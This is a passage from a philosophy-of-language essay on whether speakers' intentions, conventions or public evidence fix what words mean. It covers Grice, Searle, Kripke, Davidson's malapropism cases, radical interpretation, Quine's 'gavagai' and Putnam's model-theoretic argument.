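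Donnellan replied in *Putting Humpty Dumpty Together Again* (1968) that intentions depend on expectations. Someone who knows that people can't fly may flap his arms, but not with the intention of taking off. Likewise, a speaker can't ordinarily intend a hearer to understand "glory" as "knock-down argument" if she sees no chance that he will. Humpty Dumpty seems not to have expected Alice to understand him, since he tells her that of course she doesn't know what he means until he explains. The Open University's teaching material adds that Humpty Dumpty's boast is about what he chooses and wants words to mean, and neither choosing nor wanting is the same as intending.

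The reply allows that what a speaker can mean by a word may change with the circumstances. Donnellan remarked that if he ended his own article with "There's glory for you", his readers would understand him because they knew the story. He could then mean "a nice knock-down argument" by "glory", although no dictionary gives it that sense.

Devitt considers several versions of the claim that an intention requires some expectation of success. The strongest says that people can intend only what they believe they will do, and the weakest says that they can't intend what they believe to be impossible. He rejects them all, using the example of a shipwrecked swimmer whose only hope is to reach the shore. She may be convinced that she can't make it and still set out intending to get there, because she knows that she has been wrong before and has nothing to lose. Devitt credits Donnellan himself with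 the point that people may try anything when their lives are at stake, however poor they think their chances. He concludes that there is only a psychological tendency for people to be less likely to intend something when they are less confident of achieving it.

On Devitt's version, Humpty Dumpty's feat is unlikely but not impossible. This is acceptable if we distinguish speaker meaning from word meaning. A lost traveller might shout the only foreign word she knows, hoping that someone will take it as a call for help. She means that she needs help, even if the word means "cheese".

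### The soldier with one line of German

The American philosopher John Searle thought a similar case refuted Grice. In *What Is a Speech Act?* (1965), he imagined Italian troops capturing an American soldier during the Second World War. The soldier wants them to believe he is German so that they will let him go, but he doesn't know enough German or Italian to tell them so. He recites the one line of German he remembers from school, a line by Goethe that means "Do you know the land where the lemon trees bloom?" He hopes the Italians don't know German and will recognise that he is trying to tell them he is a German soldier.

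Searle imagined an American soldier, captured by Italian troops, who recites a German line about lemon trees to make them believe he is a German soldier. Searle argued that the soldier meets Grice's conditions for meaning something but doesn't mean "I am a German soldier" by the line. He concluded that what people can mean by words depends at least partly on what the words mean. He therefore added the condition that the speaker must intend the hearer to recognise his intention through the hearer's knowledge of the rules for the sentence.

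The case can be read in two ways, and neither does much harm to Grice's account. The soldier may expect the Italians to notice that he is speaking German and conclude that he is German. His line then works like the photograph, since they could have drawn the same conclusion from overhearing him talk in his sleep, and Grice's third clause is not satisfied. Or he may expect them to assume that the sentence says he is a German soldier, in which case it is much less odd to say that this is what he meant.

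In 1969 Grice defended a verdict of the second kind with the case of a girl learning French who wrongly believes that a certain French sentence means "Help yourself to a piece of cake". An adult who knows the sentence's real meaning and her mistake says it to her near some cake, and she helps herself, as he intended. Grice thought the adult clearly meant that she should have some cake. The example is persuasive about what the adult meant, but it doesn't change what the French sentence means. Searle's condition still seems right for ordinary speech, in which people rely on their hearers to know the language.

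### The wrong picture on the wall

In *Dthat* (1978), David Kaplan describes a speaker who points, without turning round, to a place behind him where a picture of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had hung for years. The speaker says that it is a picture of one of the greatest philosophers of the twentieth century. He does not know that someone has replaced Carnap's picture with one of Spiro Agnew, Richard Nixon's vice president.

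Kaplan concluded that the speaker has said something false about the picture of Agnew. The speaker had Carnap's picture in mind, but his words and gesture picked out Agnew's. Kaplan later gave intentions a larger role, and Stone and Stojnić quote his 1989 remark that a pointing gesture is "a mere externalization" of an inner intention. Stone and Stojnić hold that the content of a sentence remains publicly available when an intention misfires, and they support this with a similar case in which a doctor points at the wrong room.

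Those who think intention determines reference can reply that the speaker had two relevant intentions. He intended to talk about the picture behind him and about the picture of Carnap, which he thought were the same. He expected his audience to identify the picture by following his finger, so the first intention is the communicative one, and his words refer to the picture behind him, which is of Agnew.

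This gives the right result, but it needs a reason to put one intention ahead of the other. Devitt notes that a speaker with several beliefs about a thing can have an intention to refer to it for each belief. If some of the beliefs are false, the intentions point to different things, and we can't tell from a list of them what she referred to. In Kaplan's case, the obvious reason for preferring the first intention is that it matches the gesture, which the audience can see.

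### The man raking leaves

In *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference*, Kripke (1977) describes two people who see Smith in the distance and take him for Jones. One asks what Jones is doing, and the other replies that he is raking the leaves. Even in this conversation, "Jones" names Jones, not Smith, but in a sense the speakers are talking about Smith. Kripke calls Jones the semantic referent of the name and Smith the speaker's referent.

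Kripke explains the difference with two intentions. A speaker has a general intention to use "Jones" for a certain man, and this determines the semantic referent. On this occasion she also has a specific intention to talk about the man she can see. Usually both intentions concern the same person, but here she is mistaken and they concern different people. Kripke suggests treating Donnellan's martini drinker the same way. The guest referred to the man with the glass of water, but it doesn't follow that the phrase "the man drinking a martini" did.

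Kripke's distinction is useful to both Grice's critics and his defenders, because it lets them agree that the speakers have Smith in mind without concluding that the name now refers to him. But it doesn't support Grice's whole project. Kripke defines the speaker's referent as the thing the speaker wants to talk about and believes to be the semantic referent. Bianchi (2019), in *Speaker's reference, semantic reference, and the Gricean project*, argues that this definition is incompatible with explaining semantic reference in terms of speaker's reference. The definition already relies on semantic reference, so the explanation would be circular. A Gricean needs a definition of speaker's reference that doesn't mention what words refer to.

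### Whether authors decide what their works mean

Literary critics have argued about the same question at greater length, and they often can't ask a poet what a line means. In *The Intentional Fallacy* (1946), the critic W. K. Wimsatt and the philosopher Monroe Beardsley denied that an author's intention is the standard for judging a poem. On interpretation, they argued that a poem is made of words in a public language, so readers learn what it means from its wording, with the help of dictionaries, grammars and the literature from which the words take their associations. In their view, a poet's letters and reported remarks may show what he hoped to convey, but they can't make the poem convey it.

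One of Wimsatt and Beardsley's examples is a line in T. S. Eliot's *The Love Song of J. Alfred Prufrock*, in which Prufrock says he has heard mermaids singing. A reader might wonder whether the line alludes to a poem in which John Donne asks someone to teach him to hear mermaids sing. They recommended asking whether the allusion makes sense in Eliot's poem. Eliot was alive, so a critic could also have written to ask him, but they thought his answer would have no bearing on what the poem means.

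E. D. Hirsch argued in *Validity in Interpretation* (1967) that a sequence of words means nothing in particular until someone means something by it or understands something from it. Different readers understand different things, so if we set the author's meaning aside, nothing makes one reading correct and another mistaken. His test case was William Wordsworth's short poem about a dead woman whom the earth carries round with its rocks, stones and trees. Cleanth Brooks found in it the speaker's horror at her lifelessness, while F. W. Bateson found consolation, because she has become part of the life of nature. Hirsch thought the readings were incompatible but that the words could support either. He thought Bateson's more probable because Wordsworth did not regard rocks and trees as dead things at that time.

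Hirsch defined verbal meaning as what someone has willed to convey by certain words and can share with others through those words. An author therefore cannot make a word mean whatever he chooses, as Humpty Dumpty claimed to do. Convention limits what Wordsworth could have meant, and his intention determines which of the permissible meanings the poem has.

Beardsley's later work includes a difficult case for this view. In 1744 Mark Akenside wrote of God raising his "plastic arm", when "plastic" meant able to shape things. Beardsley argued that the line has since acquired a new meaning, which Akenside could not have intended. Hirsch could reply that a modern reader who imagines an artificial arm has simply misread the poem, and most editors would presumably add a footnote to prevent this. But the footnote could explain what the word meant in the English of 1744 without mentioning Akenside's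 intentions, so the example doesn't favour Hirsch over a critic who relies on the conventions of the author's time.

Neither side's main argument settles the matter. We often can't find out what a poet intended, but that doesn't show that his intention is irrelevant, just as the manager's absence doesn't show that hers is. Hirsch's argument gives us a reason to want a single standard of correctness, but an ambiguous poem may not have one. Wimsatt and Beardsley also said that practical messages, unlike poems, succeed only if we correctly infer the intention behind them, an exception that matters for instructions.

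### Making meanings or choosing among them

Hirsch's position suggests a compromise, in which convention supplies the possible meanings and intention selects one. This works well for the manager's sentence. English permits readings A and B, and if she had A in mind, she said A. If she wanted the assistant to move the reports to an archive, she meant that but didn't say it.

Grice's followers can object that this compromise overstates the role of convention. The mime had no conventional meanings to select from. Even with words, intention may play a part before convention has limited the possible meanings. Stone and Stojnić discuss the sentence "He noticed a weird racket in the closet", in which "racket" may be either of two words, one for a piece of sports equipment and one for a noise. On Kaplan's view, the speaker's intention determines which word she used, so we can't list the meanings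 convention allows until we know something about what she intended. Grice would add that the conventions themselves come from what earlier speakers intended.

Others think the compromise gives intention too large a role. Suppose the manager had A in mind but wrote her message just after complaining that the drafts were cluttering the folder. Any sensible assistant would choose B. Those who think her intention selects the meaning will say that she said A and the assistant reasonably misunderstood, while those who look to public evidence will say that she said B by mistake. The philosopher Jerrold Levinson defends a version of the second view for literature, on which a work means what a well-informed audience would most reasonably take its author to have meant. The two sides can agree about what the manager wanted and disagree only about what her sentence meant, though that disagreement may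 affect who is blamed for the missing drafts.

That disagreement can't arise if the speaker had no intention that would select a reading. Grice noticed that when a philosopher has to explain an unclear passage in his own work, his answer may be more like a decision about how to take the words than a memory of what he meant. The same would be true of the manager who copied her instruction from a checklist.

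## The view that interpretation needs no shared conventions

If convention supplied the possible meanings of a sentence and intention only chose among them, nobody could understand Mrs Malaprop, a character in Richard Brinsley Sheridan's play *The Rivals* (1775) who is proud of her vocabulary but keeps picking the wrong word. When a letter mocks the way she talks, she protests that if she is good at anything, it is "a nice derangement of epitaphs", by which she means a nice arrangement of epithets. No convention of English gives her words that meaning, but audiences understand her.

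Davidson's *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs* takes its title from Mrs Malaprop, who means "a nice arrangement of epithets", and explains how her hearers understand her. Disordered tomb inscriptions would be an absurd thing to boast about, so her hearers realize that something is wrong, and the sound of the words suggests what she means. Hearers can understand a speaker in this way whether or not anyone has made a mistake. The comedy writer Goodman Ace produced lines like "We're all cremated equal" on purpose. When Davidson read a magazine article about Ace, he wrongly thought that its author had misused the word "malaprop", yet he knew what the author meant.

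The philosopher Jonathan Bennett doubted that he had ever heard anyone shout "Water!" to warn of fire and expect to be understood. Davidson replied that such things happen all the time, if we include less dramatic cases. Every new nickname, visitor or baby brings a name that hearers must learn to interpret during the conversation. If the manager had typed "Delete the old retorts", her assistant would have looked for reports rather than witty replies.

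### First meaning

Davidson thought that when Mrs Malaprop said "a nice derangement of epitaphs", her words themselves meant, on that occasion, a nice arrangement of epithets. He called this their first meaning. It would be natural to say instead that she meant this but her words meant something else, like the lost traveller who calls for help by shouting the foreign word for "cheese".

He defined first meaning through the order of a speaker's intentions. In his example, the philosopher Diogenes tells Alexander the Great to stop blocking his sunlight. Diogenes intends Alexander to interpret the words as saying that Diogenes wants him to move. By this he intends to make Alexander move, and by that, perhaps, to leave posterity a good anecdote. The first meaning comes from the earliest of these intentions that Diogenes needs Alexander to recognise, in the way Grice described. It is what the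 speaker intends the hearer to take the words themselves to mean, apart from any further purpose.

First meaning usually matches the meaning a good dictionary gives, but malapropisms show that it can differ. It also leaves out irony and hints, so it isn't everything a speaker means. In an example that Abreu retells in *Temperate Semantic Conventionalism*, someone who has been listening to Mrs Malaprop remarks, "And that's a nice derangement of words." The first meaning is that the words are nicely arranged, and the speaker intends this ironically. If only conventional meaning counted as literal, it would be hard to say what the irony reverses.

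### Before, during and after an exchange

Davidson described understanding in terms of two "theories". Each theory describes how someone is disposed to interpret whatever a particular speaker might say, and people don't consciously hold either one.

The hearer's prior theory describes how he is prepared to interpret the speaker before she speaks, and his passing theory describes how he actually interprets her. The speaker's prior theory is what she believes the hearer's prior theory to be. Her passing theory is the one she intends him to use. In the play, Mrs Malaprop is talking to Captain Absolute. If he understands her, the exchange goes like this:

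| Stage | Mrs Malaprop | The captain |
|---|---|---|
| Before she speaks (prior theories) | expects him to take "epitaphs" to mean epithets | is ready to take "epitaphs" to mean tomb inscriptions |
| When he understands her (passing theories) | intends him to take "epitaphs" to mean epithets | takes "epitaphs" to mean epithets |
| Before her next remark (new prior theories) | expects the same as before | may be ready to hear "epitaphs" as epithets from her, but not from anyone else |

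Mrs Malaprop and her hearers understand each other because their passing theories match, although their prior theories did not. When Donnellan wrote "There's glory for you", he and his readers all began with a prior theory on which "glory" means glory, and all came to interpret it as "a nice knock-down argument". Davidson says that both speakers "get away with it", Donnellan deliberately and Mrs Malaprop without noticing. Humpty Dumpty doesn't, because he knows that Alice has no way to work out what he means.

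Davidson speaks of a whole theory even when only a word or two has changed, because "epitaphs" takes on the whole role that "epithets" normally has in English. The captain now has to accept that "villainous" could be one of Mrs Malaprop's epitaphs, and that a stonemason carving one would have to carve an adjective.

### The principle Davidson gives up

Davidson tests three plausible principles about first meaning in language:

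1. It is systematic. People interpret a sentence from the meanings of its words and the way they fit together.
2. It is shared. To communicate regularly, speaker and hearer need the same method of interpreting the speaker's words.
3. It is prepared. Speaker and hearer learned that method before the conversation, and it consists of conventions or regularities.

Davidson keeps the requirement that meaning be systematic because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains, he thought nobody could learn a language unless a finite stock of words and rules yielded the meaning of every sentence. He also keeps the requirement that meaning be shared, but what people must share is a passing theory, and he gives up the claim that they must have learned it in advance. Mrs Malaprop and the captain began the conversation with different theories, and neither had learned beforehand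 the one they ended up sharing.

A conventionalist might claim only that speakers share a basic framework, such as the grammar of English and a core vocabulary, which everyone learns and then adjusts. Davidson replies that a framework this general isn't enough to interpret any particular remark. He adds that frameworks differ between speakers, citing research which suggests that people who seem to speak the same dialect form the plurals of unfamiliar words by different rules. That research is weak evidence against conventionalism, because people with different rules may still agree about almost every plural they hear, and their speech is easy to follow because of that agreement.

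Davidson concluded that "there is no such thing as a language" if a language is, as many philosophers and linguists have supposed, a structure that speakers acquire and then apply to cases. He thought people instead arrive at passing theories by "wit, luck, and wisdom", with rules of thumb but no strict rules. He accepted that this removes the boundary between knowing a language and knowing our way around the world. Lepore and Ludwig report that the British philosopher Michael Dummett objected that the argument, if it succeeded, would undermine Davidson's own programme in the philosophy of language.

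### Fire on the stage

Davidson had already argued against conventionalism in *Communication and Convention* (1982; Polish translation, *Komunikacja i konwencje*, 1997). In one of his examples, an actor's part requires him to shout "Fire!" and point to the smoke. A real fire then breaks out, and he shouts the same thing to warn the audience. A conventional sign meaning "I am really asserting this" wouldn't help him, because he would have used it in the play as well, and liars would use it too. So no convention can guarantee that a speaker is sincere.

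This makes it harder to explain meaning by sincere use. It doesn't refute Lewis, because his convention of truthfulness requires only that people generally try to say what is true, not that they have a sign that proves their sincerity. "Fire!" means the same in both of the actor's shouts, and Davidson took this as evidence that a sentence's literal meaning is independent of the further purposes people use it for.

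Davidson's more direct objection to Lewis concerns time. A convention is a regularity, so it has to last or recur. But two people can understand each other while using different words for the same things, as long as they agree on what the speaker's words mean when she utters them. That agreement may last only a moment. Davidson accepted that common habits of speech save much work when we order a meal or give a taxi driver directions, since we don't have time to develop a new theory of what each stranger means. But he thought that language is a condition of convention, and not the reverse as some philosophers hold, because a convention requires beliefs and desires that only creatures with a language have.

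### Interpreting a stranger from scratch

The claim that people could have done without conventions from the start needs a case in which two people share none. Davidson had described such a case, which he called radical interpretation, in 1973. The interpreter doesn't know the speaker's language and has no dictionary or bilingual friend. She can rely only on what he does and what is happening around him.

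Suppose the speaker is a German called Kurt. The interpreter may be able to tell that Kurt accepts a sentence as true, for instance because he nods, before she knows what it means. But whether he accepts it depends on both what the sentence means and what he believes. She could work out one of these if she knew the other, but she knows neither.

Davidson's solution is the principle of charity, which requires the interpreter to look for meanings and beliefs that make the speaker rational and, where possible, right about his surroundings. Over four days, the interpreter sits with Kurt at his window and tries out the sentence "Es regnet". On Monday it is raining, and he nods. On Tuesday the weather is dry and on Wednesday it is snowing. The window is dry on both days, and he shakes his head each time. On Thursday it is not raining, but a neighbour's sprinkler is wetting the window, and he nods.

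| What "Es regnet" might mean | The false beliefs Kurt would then have |
|---|---|
| It is raining | on Thursday, that it is raining |
| It is not raining | on Monday, that it is not raining; on Tuesday and Wednesday, that it is |
| Water is running down the window | none |

Charity counts heavily against the reading "It is not raining", which would make Kurt wrong about the weather on three days out of four. If the interpreter only counted errors, she would choose "Water is running down the window". But on Thursday she takes him outside, shows him the sprinkler, brings him back and tries the sentence again. He shakes his head, although water is still running down the glass. If the sentence were about the window, he would now be denying something he can plainly see. If it is about rain, he made an understandable mistake and then corrected it.

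The interpreter has therefore worked out a meaning and a belief together: "Es regnet" means that it is raining, and for a while Kurt wrongly believed that it was. She can write the meaning as a truth condition by saying that Kurt's utterance of "Es regnet" is true if and only if it is raining near him when he says it.

The interpreter can use other sentences to extend her theory. Suppose Kurt accepts "Es schneit" when it is snowing, and accepts "Es regnet nicht" exactly when he rejects "Es regnet". If "nicht" is a negation, he should accept "Es schneit nicht" when it is not snowing, and the interpreter can predict this before she has heard anyone say it. By adding words and rules, she can build a finite theory that gives a truth condition for every sentence Kurt could utter. The logician Alfred Tarski devised theories of this kind for formal languages, and Davidson argued that knowing such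 a theory would be enough for interpretation. Quine, whose imagined translator was the model for this interpreter, thought that rival theories would pass every test.

### From sometimes to never

Abreu accepts that people can sometimes do without a convention for a particular word, but denies that they could do without conventions altogether. Malapropisms are not evidence that they could. When the sitcom character Archie Bunker says that we need a few laughs to break up the "monogamy", his hearers work out that he means "monotony" because the rest of the sentence is ordinary English and the two words sound similar. The similarity would not help someone who didn't know the word "monotony". If Archie had replaced every word in his sentence, his hearers would have had very little evidence of what he meant.

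Abreu thinks malapropisms show that applying conventions automatically is never enough for interpretation. A hearer who did only that would not notice when a speaker departed from them, so hearers must always watch for departures, even when the speaker turns out to have used every word in the standard way. This seems right, but watching may take little effort. People notice a wrong note in a familiar tune without studying each note, and hearers may likewise need to think hard only when a sentence sounds odd.

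Kurt is a better example for Davidson, because he and the interpreter start with no shared conventions. Abreu objects that they end up with one. Davidson himself said that the best a speaker in this position can do is apply a limited set of sounds consistently to things he thinks the hearer can notice. By the time the interpreter has understood "Es regnet", Kurt uses it for rain and she takes it that way. Each expects the other to continue, which gives each a reason to do the same. Both prefer this to confusion, another sound would have worked equally well, and all of this is common knowledge between them. These are Lewis's conditions for a convention, and they would hold even if Kurt had invented the sentence.

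Davidson could reply that this convention can't explain how the interpreter understood Kurt, since it exists only once she has understood him. Abreu answers that speakers wouldn't behave so regularly unless they had a convention or the prospect of one. But speakers who have only the prospect of a convention don't yet have one. From the beginning, the case requires only that one person use his words consistently, which is less than Lewis's definition requires.

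In a book that Abreu discusses, Lepore and Ludwig defend Davidson in a different way. They argue that if behaviour and circumstances determine what a speaker means, then an interpreter without our limits of knowledge and insight could in principle understand anyone without first knowing any conventions. Abreu replies that the question is what limited creatures need to understand each other, so we can't ignore their limits. He also doubts that the facts about Kurt's speech would be the same if Kurt had no hope of a shared use. His point about limits is persuasive if the aim is to explain human communication, but Davidson can fairly appeal to a more capable interpreter if the aim is only to show that meaning doesn't consist in convention.

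Even so, Davidson's own method seems to require something close to a convention. The interpreter could reject the reading about the window only because "Es regnet" meant the same after the walk as it had on Monday. If Kurt's words changed meaning each time he spoke, each truth condition would apply to only one utterance, and nothing she observed later could be evidence for or against it. The captain can adjust to one strange remark because his prior theory has worked for thousands of ordinary ones. This is hard to reconcile with Davidson's conclusion that linguistic communication doesn't require rule-governed repetition, unless he means only that no particular remark requires it. If O'Connor is right that one person can have a convention with herself, Kurt's consistent use may already be one.

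Armstrong (2016), in *Coordination, Triangulation, and Language Use*, argues that Davidson also misjudged how conventions develop over time. On Lewis's account, a first success can serve as a precedent, so an improvised use can start a convention. If the captain and Mrs Malaprop kept talking about her epitaphs, they would soon have a convention of their own, though this doesn't explain how he understood her the first time.

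### Triangulation

Davidson's alternative account of what makes language possible relies on triangulation, a relation in which at least two creatures respond to the same world and to each other. When it rains, for example, Kurt and the interpreter both respond to the rain, and each notices how the other responds.

One role of the second person is to identify what Kurt's words are about. Rain causes a sound, the sound stirs Kurt's eardrums, his nerves fire, and he says "Es regnet". If we consider Kurt alone, he might be responding to any stage in this sequence. The interpreter can't observe his nerves, but she can observe the rain, and Davidson argued that the relevant cause is the one they both respond to. Triangulation also allows for error. When Kurt nodded on Thursday and the interpreter could see that the street was dry, their responses differed, and one of them could be wrong.

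According to Armstrong, we can reach Davidson's account by relaxing two features of Lewis's, common interests and stability over time. Two people can triangulate on an object even if they have never used a word for it before and don't expect to use that word again. Armstrong thinks this makes Davidson's account too unconstrained to be a general model of language use. But he also thinks Lewis's account is incomplete, because people sometimes communicate when they lack common interests or common knowledge. He concludes that explaining language requires both coordination and triangulation.

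Kurt's case supports a combination of this kind. Triangulation helps explain why his words are about the weather rather than his nerves, but it doesn't by itself distinguish "It is raining" from "The weather is wet", since he and the interpreter respond to both the rain and the wet weather. The interpreter has to compare what Kurt says on different days, in fog or after a storm, and those comparisons rely on his using the words consistently. So triangulation explains how interpretation could begin without a convention, but it doesn't remove the need for regular use.

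Readers of written messages depend even more on what they have learned in advance. The interpreter could take Kurt outside and watch him change his mind, but an assistant reading a message from a manager who has left for the airport can't point at a file and see how she reacts. He has only his prior theory of how she writes, the contents of the folder and his memory of recent conversations.

Davidson held that what a speaker's words mean depends partly on the clues she has given her hearer, or justifiably believes the hearer has, and so she can be wrong about what her words mean. The manager who had reading A in mind had just been complaining about the drafts, so she had no good reason to expect her assistant to read the sentence as she intended. On Davidson's view, it is therefore doubtful that her words meant what she had in mind. It doesn't follow that they had the other meaning, because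 she never intended anyone to read them that way.

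## The view that meaning is never fully determinate

The interpreter who worked out that "Es regnet" means that it is raining had matched a whole sentence with the weather. Quine thought that translating single words, or sentences about things that nobody can point to, requires choices that no fact about the speaker could show to be right or wrong. Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke later published arguments with similarly drastic conclusions, though neither simply recommended accepting those conclusions.

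### The rabbit and its parts

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagined a linguist studying a language that no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "There's a rabbit" and tests her guess in different situations, as Kurt's interpreter did. Quine compared sentences by their stimulus meaning, which consists of the stimulations that would lead a speaker to assent to a sentence and those that would lead her to dissent. He thought the linguist's guess about the sentence was a genuine hypothesis, because the stimulus meanings of "Gavagai" and "There's a rabbit" either match or they don't.

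Quine thought the word "gavagai" might apply to rabbits, to rabbit stages (brief slices of a rabbit's life), or to rabbit parts still attached to the rabbit. It might also name a single scattered object made up of all the rabbits in the world. Speakers would assent to the sentence "Gavagai" in the same circumstances whichever of these the word meant, because whenever a rabbit is in view, so are its parts and its present stage. Pointing doesn't settle which is meant, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of one.

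The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but a yes would not settle whether gavagais are rabbits or rabbit stages. Suppose she sees a rabbit at noon and again at one o'clock, asks her question using a local expression that she takes to mean "is the same as", and is told yes. This suggests that gavagais are rabbits, since the stages she saw at the two times are different. But the answer fits rabbit stages equally well if the expression means "is a stage of the same animal as". She can only test her translation of the expression by relying on her translations of plurals, pronouns and other small words, and she could adjust those too.

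The argument has four steps:

1. What people's words mean depends only on how they are disposed to speak in observable circumstances.
2. More than one translation manual can fit all of those dispositions.
3. Two such manuals can give translations of the same sentence that are incompatible with each other.
4. So no fact makes one manual right and the other wrong.

The second and third steps concern evidence, and the first turns the argument into one about facts. Without it, meaning could depend on something besides behaviour, and the manuals might fit the evidence equally well although only one was correct. Quine rejected that possibility, insisting that the choice between manuals lacks "an objective matter to be right or wrong about".

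He defended the first step by pointing out that children learn their language from other people's observable behaviour. This is a good reason to think that meaning can't be wholly hidden from observers, but it doesn't show that nothing besides behaviour contributes to it. Children and their parents may, for instance, share an inborn tendency to treat whole animals as the things that words stand for. Quine considered the suggestion that a bilingual's brain might contain the correct pairing of sentences. He replied that a second bilingual could have a conflicting pairing in his brain and still speak both languages the same way as the first.

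The second step is also open to doubt. Quine admitted that he couldn't produce two complete rival translation manuals for a real language, because the second would require redoing all the work of translation. Dolan (1967) objected that Quine had considered only a fragment of the relevant evidence, and that the full evidence may settle a question that part of it leaves open.

In practice linguists would choose rabbits. *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) quotes Quine's later description of the maxim behind this choice, that a short expression probably refers to an enduring object that moves as a whole against its background. Quine called the maxim sensible and said he would recommend no other, but he thought a linguist who follows it is imposing an answer.

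The philosopher Gareth Evans argued in *Identity and Predication* (1975) that translators have much less choice once words combine. Suppose the language has a word for white things, and speakers accept "white gavagai" when they see a white rabbit but not when they see a brown rabbit with a white tail. If "gavagai" meant "rabbit part", speakers should accept the phrase in both cases, since the tail is a white part. A translator who favours parts could say that the word for white really means "belonging to a white animal". But speakers also call the brown rabbit's tail white, and that tail doesn't belong to a white animal, so she needs two meanings for one word.

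Quine allowed manuals to translate a word differently in different contexts, so this doesn't rule out her manual. Evans argued that a theory of meaning should explain how speakers understand new combinations of words, and the translation "rabbit" explains this better than "rabbit parts" does. That is a strong reason to reject "rabbit parts" if the best explanation of people's speech can tell us what their words mean.

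### Changing every word at once

Another of Quine's arguments avoids Evans's objection by changing what all words refer to at once. Reynolds, in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, calls it Quine's favourite argument that nothing settles what words refer to. A proxy function is a rule that pairs each thing with exactly one thing, its proxy. Quine uses one to reinterpret the language so that every word applies to the proxies of the things it applied to before.

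Consider a world with three people, Ann, Bo and Cy, in which "sleeps" is true of Ann and Bo. Let Bo be the proxy of Ann, Cy the proxy of Bo, and Ann the proxy of Cy. On the new interpretation, "Ann" refers to Bo, "Bo" refers to Cy and "Cy" refers to Ann. Since "sleeps" was true of Ann and Bo on the original interpretation, it is true of their proxies, Bo and Cy, on the new one.

| Sentence | Usual interpretation | New interpretation |
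|---|---|---|
| "Ann sleeps" | Ann is one of Ann and Bo: true | Bo is one of Bo and Cy: true |
| "Bo sleeps" | Bo is one of Ann and Bo: true | Cy is one of Bo and Cy: true |
| "Cy sleeps" | Cy is not one of Ann and Bo: false | Ann is not one of Bo and Cy: false |

The same result holds for every other sentence we can build from these words. The truth of a sentence with "not", "and" or "or" depends only on the truth of its parts, which hasn't changed. "Someone sleeps" is still true and "Everyone sleeps" is still false, because two people out of three satisfy "sleeps" on both interpretations. Sentences with "is the same person as" keep their truth values because no two people have the same proxy. We can add a verb such as "watches" and reinterpret it in the same way. If Ann watches Bo, the reinterpreted verb is true of Bo and Cy, in that order.

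We can also make the two interpretations give sentences the same truth values if the facts change, by taking "sleeps" to mean "is the proxy of someone who is asleep". "Cy sleeps" is then true if Ann is the proxy of someone who is asleep. Since Ann is Cy's proxy, the sentence is true exactly when Cy is asleep, as before. So the two interpretations assign every name a different referent but give every sentence the same truth condition.

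This argument concerns facts, and it assumes that a theory of reference only has to get the truth conditions of sentences right. If so, nothing else could make "Ann" refer to Ann and not to Bo. Evans's question about white tails doesn't help here, because the proxy for every white thing satisfies the reinterpreted "white" in every combination.

According to Bennett's *Critical notice of Davidson's Inquiries into Truth and Interpretation* (1985), Davidson agreed with Quine that reference is unavoidably indeterminate but objected to describing this as relativity about what exists. An interpreter may have to decide arbitrarily whether a speaker's word refers to rabbits or to their proxies. For Davidson, this is only a decision about how to match the speaker's sentences with the interpreter's own.

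Davidson compared the choice between interpretations to the choice between temperature scales. Temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit. The numbers differ, but on both scales the second temperature is halfway between the others, and neither 20 nor 68 is more correct. We make mistakes only if we mix the scales, and we would also make mistakes if we mixed the two interpretations of our small language. If "Bo" refers to Cy but "sleeps" keeps its usual meaning, "Bo sleeps" changes from true to false.

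The comparison shows that indeterminate reference need not make language defective. How much it explains depends on whether a theory of reference has to get anything right besides the truth conditions of sentences. We can check that two thermometers measure the same thing without choosing a scale, for instance by seeing whether heat flows between two objects. For Davidson, the truth conditions of sentences play a similar role, because he thought we assign reference to words only to explain sentences. A philosopher who thinks "Ann" also has a direct connection to Ann will say the new interpretation gets something wrong, even though every sentence keeps the same truth conditions.

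### Putnam's ideal theory

The permutation left false sentences false, but the American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that other interpretations can make false theories true. Suppose someone's theory of our small world is that Ann and Bo sleep and Cy doesn't, when in fact only Cy is asleep. If we take "sleeps" to be true of exactly Ann and Bo, whatever they are doing, the theory is true.

Anyone could refute that theory by looking at the three people. Putnam was concerned with an ideal theory, which fits every observation and is as simple and coherent as possible. Many realists believe that even an ideal theory might be false. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) reconstructs Putnam's argument against these realists.

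An ideal theory is consistent, so some possible arrangement of things would make it true. If the real world contains enough things, we can pair them one by one with the things in that arrangement and interpret each word of the theory to match. The theory is then true of the real world on this interpretation. The next premise is that an interpretation counts as intended if it makes our whole theory true. The ideal theory is therefore true on an intended interpretation, so it can't be false.

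Lewis compares this to a joke about a philosopher who says that his critic's counterexample must rest on a misunderstanding, because he intended his theory to have no counterexamples. The premise about intended interpretations is less silly, because we do introduce some words through a theory. When a detective says that Jack the Ripper committed certain murders, he gives that name to whoever committed them. But this works because words like "murder" already have meanings. If we try to introduce the whole vocabulary at once, no older words limit what the new ones can mean.

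Putnam's argument is about facts, since he considers everything speakers do with their language, not just what an observer has recorded. He concludes in *Models and Reality* that the total use of a language does not "fix" a single intended interpretation. He didn't believe reference is as wildly indeterminate as this suggests. PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument* gives an example in which "cat" might apply to cherries, and explains that Putnam took such results to reduce his opponents' form of realism to absurdity.

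### "Just more theory"

Many philosophers would reply that the argument ignores causes. "Ann" refers to Ann because she has the right causal connection to people's use of the name, so an interpretation that assigns it to Bo is wrong. Putnam answered that a causal theory of reference is "just more theory". We would be adding sentences such as "Ann is the cause of our using the name 'Ann'" to our theory, and we can reinterpret those sentences too. If "Ann" refers to Bo, we can let "is the cause of" hold between Bo and whatever Ann causes, and the added sentence will still be true.

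Lewis thought this confused two requirements. The first is that the sentences of the causal theory come out true on the intended interpretation. The second is that the intended interpretation actually assigns each name to the thing that causes people to use it. Reinterpreting words makes only the first easy to meet. Similarly, an office doesn't comply with a rule that only managers may delete files by calling everyone a manager.

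Putnam can keep asking what gives the word "cause" its meaning, and his opponent can't answer without using more words. Lewis accepted that nobody can win a debate under those rules, but pointed out that the opponent's account may still be correct. If causes determine what words refer to, they also determine what "cause" refers to, whether or not anyone can prove this to a sceptic.

Lewis traced the appeal of Putnam's reply to the idea that we alone decide how our words refer. If that were true, any constraint on reference would have to come from something we say or think, which could itself be reinterpreted. He concluded that reference can't be entirely up to us. This is a striking conclusion for a philosopher who had explained language by convention, because it means that what words refer to depends on the world as well as on people's conventions.

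### Which meanings are eligible

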